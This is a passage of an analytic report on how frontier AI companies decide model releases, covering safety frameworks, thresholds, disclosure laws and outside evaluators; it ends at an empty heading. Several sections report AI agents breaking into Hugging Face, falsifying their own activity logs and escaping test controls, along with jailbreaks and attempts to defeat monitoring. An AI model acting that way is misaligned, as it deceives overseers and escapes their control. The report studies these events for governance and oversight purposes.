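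The companies also hold most of the evidence. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts and asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so their analysis covers the attack but not the weeks of missed warnings before it. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents. Anthropic revised its account of its own incidents, which is a good reason not to rely on a company's first explanation, even if it is honest.

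The GPT-4o case still shows that public use can expose a fault that a company's tests missed, and that the company can reverse a hosted release within days. This is a decent reason to release models whose likely faults are visible to users and easy to undo. None of these cases supports the claim that public release is needed to discover the most dangerous faults. The worst ones came to light through security alerts, a victim's announcement and searches of old records. The autumn attacks are a stronger argument for caution about open weights and freely available hacking tools than for withholding hosted models with good safeguards.

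### The data that would settle the question

The value of a public release, as a way of learning about safety, is a difference between two quantities:

value = (later harm avoided because of faults that only public use revealed) − (harm caused by the release that would not otherwise have happened)

To estimate the first quantity, outsiders would need a log of every serious fault in each model, including those that staff caught before launch. For each fault, the log would show when signs of it first appeared, whether the model was then in testing, internal use, restricted release or public release, how long the company took to understand and fix the fault, and what harm it did. The log would also show whether a simple test could have caught the fault earlier, as one probably could have for GPT-4o.

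An experiment could measure how much a wider group of users adds. Suppose that a company gives the same version of a model to vetted partners and, separately, to a large group of volunteers from the public. The partners find 40 faults and the volunteers find 50, of which 20 are the same. The volunteers have added 30 faults that the partners missed. The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many faults exist in total:

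total faults ≈ (40 × 50) / 20 = 100

The two groups together found 70 of an estimated 100 faults, so about 30 remain. Biologists use the same method to count animals by marking and recapturing them. The estimate is probably too low because both groups tend to find the obvious faults. It also leaves out misuse by criminals. But if partners found nearly all the faults in repeated trials, the case for learning through public release would be much weaker.

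To attribute harm to a release, investigators would need to know which model and version an attacker used, and whether access came through open weights, a reseller or an ordinary account. They would also need to test whether an older model could have enabled the same attack. Security firms see the victim's systems but often cannot identify the model, while AI companies see the requests but seldom learn what happened to the victim. Matching their records would help with hosted models. No company can see what an open-weight model does on an attacker's own computer, so the best evidence would come from machines that investigators recover, and Sophos describes even one such find as unusual.

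## Do companies' own safety rules constrain release decisions?

Executives have to decide whether to release a model without complete evidence of what it will do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each explain in a safety framework how they make that decision. Each company leaves the final decision to its own people and can rewrite the rules.

### Who approves a release

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests for dangerous abilities and investigate further if a model may have reached a threshold. Under the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), they report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff appointed by the company's leadership. The group makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects. A safety committee of the board can demand information and review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI said in September 2024 that executives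 would brief the committee on the tests of major models, and that the committee could delay a release.

Anthropic's process centres on a risk report that covers many models. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), internal experts draft the report, and colleagues and usually some outsiders criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development and release can go ahead. After approving the report, they send it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version of the policy, 3.4, as current on 2 December.

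These reports appear only every three to six months. Anthropic published one on 14 August, so the next was due between mid-November and mid-February, after the launches of Fable 5.1 and 5.2. For releases between reports, the company must publish a new risk analysis only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed.

In version 3.0 of its framework, the latest covered in METR's December 2025 comparison, Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is getting close to one. If a model reaches a level, staff write a safety case arguing that the risk is acceptable, and an internal governance body has to approve it before release.

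| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Staff and some outside experts | Staff and some outside experts | Staff and some outside experts |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Experts who draft the risk report | Staff who write the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
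| Who can overrule | The board | Nobody named for ordinary decisions | Nobody named |
| What the board sees | Briefings on major models, and more on request | The report, decision and internal feedback, after approval | Not specified |

OpenAI's board has the clearest power to stop a release, although outsiders don't know how often it has used that power. Anthropic's board must approve a risk report in advance only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. No company gives its safety staff a veto. Anthropic's safety officer comes closest to having one, because the officer and the chief executive decide together, but the company doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

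### How a threshold leads to a safeguard

OpenAI's safety rules set two main thresholds for each dangerous ability. If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must not release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If it reaches the Critical threshold, the company also needs safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can, with suitable tools but no human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them.

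OpenAI applied this rule to Astra in 2026. In August it had early evidence that the model might be Critical, and it restricted work on Astra before it was sure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes plans to secure the company's research environments and extend its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring took about 20% more computing power. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, the first time it had rated any model Critical.

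Events happened in the order that the framework prescribes, and the safeguards were expensive, so Astra is good evidence that OpenAI followed its rule. It is weaker evidence that the rule caused the change, because OpenAI gave two reasons for the safeguards, Astra's possible rating and the attack on Hugging Face. The attack alone might have led the company to secure its test environments.

### Where judgement enters

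Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research looks precise. The company reaches it if it builds models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also reaches the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

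Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that more computing power and better methods normally multiply the effective scale of training by g each year. If progress speeds up by a factor of a, then:

yearly growth = g^a

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a year, so their combined growth is ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress therefore means growth of 9², or 81 times, in a year, rather than 18 times.

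In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. In the example, this is growth of 76 times a year instead of 81. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely, as the wide range of METR's later estimate shows. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

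On 9 November, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second a trend. Anthropic was right to count expectations, since an acceleration appears in test scores only after the research behind it has happened, but a forecast gives the people making it even more discretion than a measurement does.

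Earlier decisions also relied on impressions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that Anthropic's February 2026 judgement about its models' research ability rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, because most of the tests had become too easy for the models. In a survey that small, one changed answer moves the result by about six percentage points. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that month that concluding its models had not reached its threshold for AI research required judgements "more subjective than we would like".

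OpenAI is also open about its use of discretion. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, the company says that staff decide in advance which test scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The final determination also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This discretion can make the company more cautious, as it has treated some models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out.

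People also have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI generally did not specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". Two executives could interpret "sufficiently minimize" very differently and both claim to have followed the rule.

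### Changing the threshold

In standard risk management, according to Ziosi and colleagues, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses a particular risk. Anthropic has several times changed its criteria shortly before applying them. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk.

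Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research on 8 July 2026, a week before the date its August risk report covered. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company said that it wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

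Both explanations are reasonable, and staff are most likely to notice a badly written rule when a model gets close to it. But the timing makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company changed a rule to fix it or because the change was convenient. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects any frontier company to change a threshold, or find another way round it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects companies to treat an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically isn't. He would prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't apply. Anthropic's decision in November is some evidence against the more cynical view, because the company could have rewritten the threshold again or waited for clearer data.

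### Exceptions for rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company lower its own requirements if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk".

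It is unclear whether the clause will survive. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026 but still used it to rate Astra in September. In May, OpenAI (2026) had called it "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the *Frontier Governance Framework* has no exception for rivals in its rules on accepting risk. Under those rules, OpenAI does not deploy a model with too much remaining risk until it has added enough safeguards.

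The difference matters because California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish under it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The legal framework also sets a lower threshold for severe harm. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the 2025 framework concerns thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If OpenAI used the rival clause to release a model that failed the legal framework's test, it would risk breaking the law. It could avoid this by judging the remaining risk acceptable, or by amending the legal framework and publishing its reasons.

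Google DeepMind made a broader reservation in February 2025, writing that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic has made its promises depend the most on what its rivals do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

| Date of policy | When Anthropic promised to stop | Exception for rivals |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | If it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next danger level | An extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state |
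| October 2024 to May 2025 | If it lacked adequate safeguards for a model capable of catastrophic harm | It might require less if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 onwards | In two specified competitive situations | Part of the promise itself |

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's original promise to pause both development and deployment. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others moved forward, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

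Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

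Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. The leading American companies were that close in late 2026, and Anthropic could hardly have had strong evidence that all of them had contained catastrophic risk. The promises therefore probably did not apply in November, even though the company had just declared that the threshold had been met.

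A conditional promise can still help if companies can verify one another's safeguards, because each then knows that its caution won't simply hand the lead to a rival. Until they can, Anthropic's conditional promise constrains the company less than the promise it replaced. In return, Anthropic agreed to acknowledge publicly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the danger from rivals' models. It must also explain what it has done to encourage regulation if it cites rivals' models to justify going ahead.

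Declaring the threshold met also commits Anthropic to security and alignment work. It plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans ambitious security research and regular checks of its models' alignment. These measures could make a later model safer, but they do not require the company to withhold it.

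Since April 2026, the policy has also stated explicitly that Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so. In November, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) and delayed its next pretraining run. Anthropic was thus most cautious at a time when its written promises probably allowed it to continue.

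### OpenAI's new requirements

The new safety requirements that OpenAI mentioned to Axios in November may be those in its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. During research, OpenAI aims to keep models in isolated environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behaviour closely. Once customers have access, it adds protection against misuse and misalignment on a large scale.

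OpenAI had proposed a more demanding check on 28 September in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules.

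These changes address a weakness, because a check just before release comes too late to prevent accidents like the Hugging Face attack. But requiring a company to write a document constrains it only if some findings would force it to stop. OpenAI's guidelines cover safeguards, working practices and investigations of misbehaviour, but the company has not yet specified what evidence would oblige it to stop a run.

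### Testing time and internal objections

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Some testers of the reasoning model o3 had less than a week, while GPT-4's testers had six months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

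Automation saves time on tests a company already knows how to run. It helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for, the problem the GPT-4 tester described. Neither OpenAI's 2025 framework nor Anthropic's current policy sets a minimum testing period, so either company can cut testing time sharply without breaking its own rules.

There is also evidence that managers have put launch dates ahead of safety concerns. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, and that staff were invited to the launch party before the tests finished. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams. Despite staff concerns, managers also went ahead with the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 and the fast testing schedule in 2026.

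A partner can also bypass an approval process. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board to review major releases of their shared technology. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before the board had approved it. After the New York Times reported this in 2024, Microsoft denied it, then confirmed it.

Anthropic has disclosed failures too. In the first year of its safety policy, it completed one set of tests three days late, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk from these lapses minimal, and responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The later gap in its safeguards, which lasted nearly a year, was more serious. The Next Web reports that the classifiers meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons were off in contractors'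 conversations with Claude. Anthropic's rules required that protection, but if managers did not know it was missing, they could not consider this when approving models.

Companies have also delayed releases. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 to run more safety tests, and published it about a month later. In 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers raised security concerns, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*. Staff objections can stop a release at OpenAI, but they have also failed to, so the outcome seems to depend on who objects and how seriously executives take the danger at the time.

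### Did the rule change the decision?

A company can follow its safety framework without the framework influencing its release decisions. For example, if managers had already decided to launch a model in June and tests then showed that it met every requirement, the framework did not change their decision.

The delays also had different causes. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its own judgement about hacking, although its framework did not require it to. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that OpenAI staggered the release of GPT-5.6 because the Trump administration asked it to, with officials approving access customer by customer. Astra is the recent case in which a safety rule most plausibly changed the decision.

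A rule may also work without delaying a release, so looking only for late releases would miss some of its effect. Anthropic began preparing its stricter protections well before it released Claude Opus 4, and applied them because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold for helping people make weapons. The rule probably gave staff a deadline and a reason to ask for money and people. Anthropic considers this kind of pressure one of its policy's past successes.

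To tell these cases apart, an investigator would need dated records of the decision. These would show what managers planned before they saw the test results, including the release date, the safeguards and the result that would change the plan. They would also include the results, the safety staff's recommendation, any objections and the final decision. Suppose that on 1 June managers plan a full release for 1 July. On 20 June a test shows that the model has crossed a threshold, and the company releases it in August with its hacking abilities restricted. The rule probably changed that decision. But if a memo written before the test shows that managers had already chosen August because they lacked computing power, the rule may explain the restriction but not the delay.

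The record would have to include models that the company cancelled or never released, or it would leave out the decisions in which the rules mattered most. Over many models, it could also show whether results fell just below a threshold suspiciously often. Ten estimates in a row of about 1.97 against a limit of 2 would suggest that the company was adjusting its measurements to fit the decision, although a single such estimate would prove nothing.

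## Can outsiders check release decisions?

To check a release decision, outsiders need to learn what the company knew at the time and have some way to confirm it. For years companies chose how much of this to share. California law now requires some disclosure, New York law will do so from January 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice that most leading Western developers have signed. All of these rules cover released models better than models that only employees use.

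### What companies must disclose at release

California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. A company must publish a transparency report, which can be part of a system card, before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report includes basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. These larger developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

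The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Companies may black out trade secrets and security details, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare it with the blacked-out version.

SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to test the model. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier draft required yearly independent audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law requires a company only to describe its approach to outside assessment and report how much outside evaluators were involved, so a company could apparently comply by reporting that none were.

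The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* imposes nearly the same duties at release as California's law. New York amended the act in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide by the law firm DWT. New York's regulator will have broad power to write further rules, which California's regulator lacks, and fines can reach $3 million for repeat violations. DWT warns that the federal government may challenge both laws because President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI rules they consider too burdensome.

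Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Before putting one of the most capable models on the market, a developer that has signed the code gives the EU's AI Office a detailed report with test results and a description of the model's abilities. Charnock and colleagues point out that the report must also describe how the model has been used, including to develop other models. European regulators should learn more about a released model than California does, but the report doesn't have to be public.

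| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | Public transparency report | Public transparency report | Detailed report to the AI Office |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months | Confidential risk summary, normally every three months | General safety framework; a detailed report only if the model counts as being on the market |
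| Serious incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What companies must disclose about internal use

Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party, so it does not have to publish a report on a model that only its employees use. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. In New York, a developer can use a different schedule only if the regulator agrees.

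These summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers removed internal-use assessments from the bill's public disclosure requirements and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The public knows about Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2", for example, only because the company chose to disclose it.

In a January 2026 comparison of these rules, Kwon and Casper find that much depends on undefined words. Both states require a company's framework to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but neither defines "extensively". A model can move gradually from experiments to daily work, so there may be no date when anyone decides to deploy it. The EU's AI Act probably covers systems that a company builds for its own use, but it exempts those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and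 Casper think a company that uses AI to speed up its commercial development should not qualify for the exemption, but they say its boundaries are untested.

Periodic reports also suit finished products better than internal models, which keep changing. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then trains it further every day in February while connecting it to new tools. By March the system may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure under the company's own definition. The next quarterly summary might mention the improvement, but regulators would receive it after staff had relied on the stronger system for weeks.

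Regulators also have few ways to check what companies send them. Both states ask for summaries rather than test data, and neither law provides for independent verification. Researchers and customers can compare a public model's behaviour with the company's claims, but nobody outside the company can do this with an internal model. New York will have a list of large developers, because each must file a disclosure statement, but the list will not show which internal systems they run. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where US regulators have inspectors based at the plants who can see monitoring data live.

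The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a model's code, training data and weights, which is far more access than either state gives its regulators. But the bill's main sanction is a ban on releasing a model that does not comply, so it would have little force against a company that never planned a release. Officials would also need to know that a model existed before they could demand access to it.

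### When companies must report an incident

The states' incident rules have a high threshold. A "critical safety incident" includes a loss of control that kills or injures someone, or harm from a catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

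It is unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the best-known AI accident of the year, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in caused no reported injuries and little damage. However, the agents falsified their own activity logs, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who cite the UN's scientific panel on AI. Lawyers could argue either way about whether this deception raised catastrophic risk enough to require a report.

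The deadline also depends on which event it is counted from. California gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident. New York gives it 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so, if that comes first. OpenAI had warning signs weeks before it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents. If such an attack met the threshold, New York's wording would give officials a better basis than California's for arguing that the company should have reported it sooner.

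### California's suit against OpenAI

California has relied on older laws to challenge OpenAI's testing. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company on 16 November 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

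Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of deceptive safety claims. The company had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Attorney General Bonta alleges that it removed safeguards during testing, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. The accusation about safeguards is weak by itself, because testers often need to remove them to measure a model's full ability. It becomes much more serious if the test environment was as poorly secured as the complaint alleges.

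According to the complaint, OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, far more than the handful of cases the public had heard about. The number is hard to interpret without details of each case, because brief failures that staff caught at once would be much less worrying than break-ins.

Bonta, the California Attorney General, says he tried to get those details by serving OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, which he made public around 1 October, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents only in general terms. No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If they are true, even a state official with the legal power to demand documents could not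 find out what had happened inside the company. A lawsuit may get further, since a judge can order a company to hand over records and punish it for refusing.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control in the two-page document:

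1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and should prevent it from hacking other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

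Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before they have a common standard to audit against. This is a reasonable way to begin quickly, but their first reports may be hard to compare.

The accord covers training as well as release, unlike the states' public reports. It creates no legal duty. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The outside auditor reports to the company's board, and the accord as Mascellino describes it does not require anyone to publish the results. The accord could make companies safer without giving the public more information about a particular release.

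### Government testing before release

The US government also tests some models before the public can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to this testing in August 2024 with the body that later became CAISI. Later that year, the American testers and their British counterparts published joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. But in July 2026 TechCrunch reported that the government's pre-release testing was largely undisclosed.

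Government testers can find faults a company has missed. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the American and British institutes access to unreleased versions of their classifiers. The testers found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide forbidden requests in ciphers, and the companies used the results to strengthen their safeguards.

If the testing stays secret, the public cannot tell how much the testers saw, how long they had, or whether the company fixed the problems they found. A company can truthfully announce that the government tested its model even if the testers had two days and serious doubts. Secrecy matters more when officials influence the release, as they did when they approved access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer. The government could withhold dangerous details and still publish the dates of a test, the subjects it covered and the number of serious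 faults left unfixed at launch.

### The companies' record

In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities score AI companies on 100 measures of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Most of the leading American AI companies scored in the middle. They were especially secretive about their training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

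The fall occurred partly because the 2025 edition added new questions and assessed some secretive companies for the first time. The scores also provide little information about internal models, and they predate the risk reports and research measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026. A company can score highly by disclosing a lot about a model that is not at the frontier.

System cards have sometimes come late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, arguing that it was not a frontier model. In March 2025, Google gave users a first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that it described as experimental, and it published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

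All of these releases came before SB 53 took effect. A company covered by the law can no longer publish its safety information weeks after launching a new frontier model. OpenAI's argument about GPT-4.1 would not be enough by itself, because the law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it. The law is an improvement for released models, although a company can meet the deadline with a very thin report.

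### A list of facts about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose 15 disclosures to fill the gap in what regulators know about internal models. The disclosures would cover models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use them too.

For now, they leave companies to decide exactly what to publish and what to share in confidence. The table applies their general approach and their account of the costs to each item.

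| Category | What the company discloses | Main cost or risk | Who should receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones | Reveals research plans | Regulators first, the public after a short delay |
| | Scores on tests of AI research ability | Computing power and staff time | The public |
| | Share of internal computing these models use | Reveals strategy and may spur rivals | Regulators and evaluators |
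| | How their abilities differ from public models' | Low | The public |
| Usage | The kinds of work they do | May give rivals ideas | The public in outline |
| | How long they work without human guidance | Criticism, and clues about working methods | Regulators and evaluators |
| | Share of changes to training code and processes that an expert reviews | Criticism if the share is low | The public; details to evaluators |
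| Safety measures | Which safeguards are in place | Could help someone evade them | The public in outline |
| | How staff tried to defeat the safeguards | Exposes weaknesses | Regulators and evaluators |
| | Scores on misalignment and monitoring tests | Criticism if results are poor | The public; details to evaluators |
| Governance | Which uses are forbidden | Low | The public |
| | Rules for staff and ways to report concerns | Criticism if they are weak | The public |
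| | Which behaviours staff monitor, and how they would respond | Low in outline | The public; details to evaluators |
| | How the company reviews its practices | Audits may contain sensitive details | The public in outline |
| | How many people have access, and at what level | May identify targets for spies | Regulators and evaluators |

If companies will not disclose everything, Charnock and colleagues would start with four items that they think would be little burden to disclose: the behaviours staff monitor, the difference in abilities between internal and public models, the safeguards, and the share of training changes that an expert reviews. The last is particularly useful because outsiders can track it over time. It can also mislead, since a hurried expert could approve hundreds of changes a day, so they also want the company to describe how it conducts reviews.

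The paper favors regular reports over a section in each system card. A system card covers the model a company is launching, so it may omit an internal model that tests other models or works on unrelated research. Most of the work would come at the start, when the company has to list its internal models and set up the reporting. After that, staff could reuse material from system cards and the confidential reports that state law already requires.

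They also acknowledge that outsiders cannot confirm such a report without access to the models, but argue that companies have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later use a false report against them. California's suit is a test of that argument, since Bonta is using OpenAI's past assurances as evidence. But California sued only after the victim of an attack had made it public. A misleading report about a fault that never causes a public accident would be much harder to catch.

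### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can look for problems that the company does not know about and so could not report. Charnock and colleagues give the example of David Rein, a METR employee who spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for the first assessment to compare the risks of internal use across companies.

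Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has begun working with some. But a company can limit what outside assessors see or publish, as Anthropic did when it kept METR from examining how it divides its computing power.

Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had described who outside the company could stop anything. Evaluators can ask questions, warn managers and sometimes publish their findings, but managers can go ahead anyway. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a bank supervisor, Amodei's model for the role, doesn't depend on the bank for pay and can take increasingly serious steps, up to ordering the bank to act.

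They propose giving evaluators similar powers by contract. All participating companies would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own evaluators directly. A concern would go to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. As a last resort, the evaluators could stop the company from starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, or letting agents work outside an isolated environment.

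A contract would let companies start outside supervision before a law exists. New York's banks had a similar arrangement before the United States had a central bank. They examined one another through a shared clearing house, which could expel a member that failed an examination. But a company that would lose a lot of money by stopping work could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede this and expect that lasting supervision will need legislation. The independent body they describe does not exist yet.

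Having the power to stop a release also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Giving evaluators a veto immediately could also cause practical problems, because staff may speak less openly to someone who can stop their project, and a small team could block a valuable release by mistake. It may work better to give evaluators full access and a duty to report serious concerns, and to give a government agency the power to act on them. Amodei's proposed federal law would divide the work roughly this way. Until such a law exists, evaluators mainly make it harder for a company to say that it did not know about a danger.

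### Records of who decided what

Evaluators and regulators also need to know how managers used the evidence they had. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to record each important decision before acting on it. The record would include who supplied the evidence, who made the decision, who challenged it and what they said, and whether the company could still stop or reverse it. Staff would later add the outcome.

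An outside supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary naming the person responsible and stating whether anyone had objected and what happened afterwards. Objectors' names would stay private so that junior staff could speak up without risking their careers. The record would also cover earlier choices that shape a release, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

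A manager named as the one person responsible for a release may choose whatever is easiest to defend. The paper compares such managers to surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. It therefore recommends that reviewers judge whether the manager considered the evidence and answered objections, rather than whether the release turned out well, since that depends partly on luck.

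Three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption, which they disclose. The main idea is familiar from other fields. For example, auditors sign company accounts and pilots sign checklists before a flight.

### Time to build and time to check

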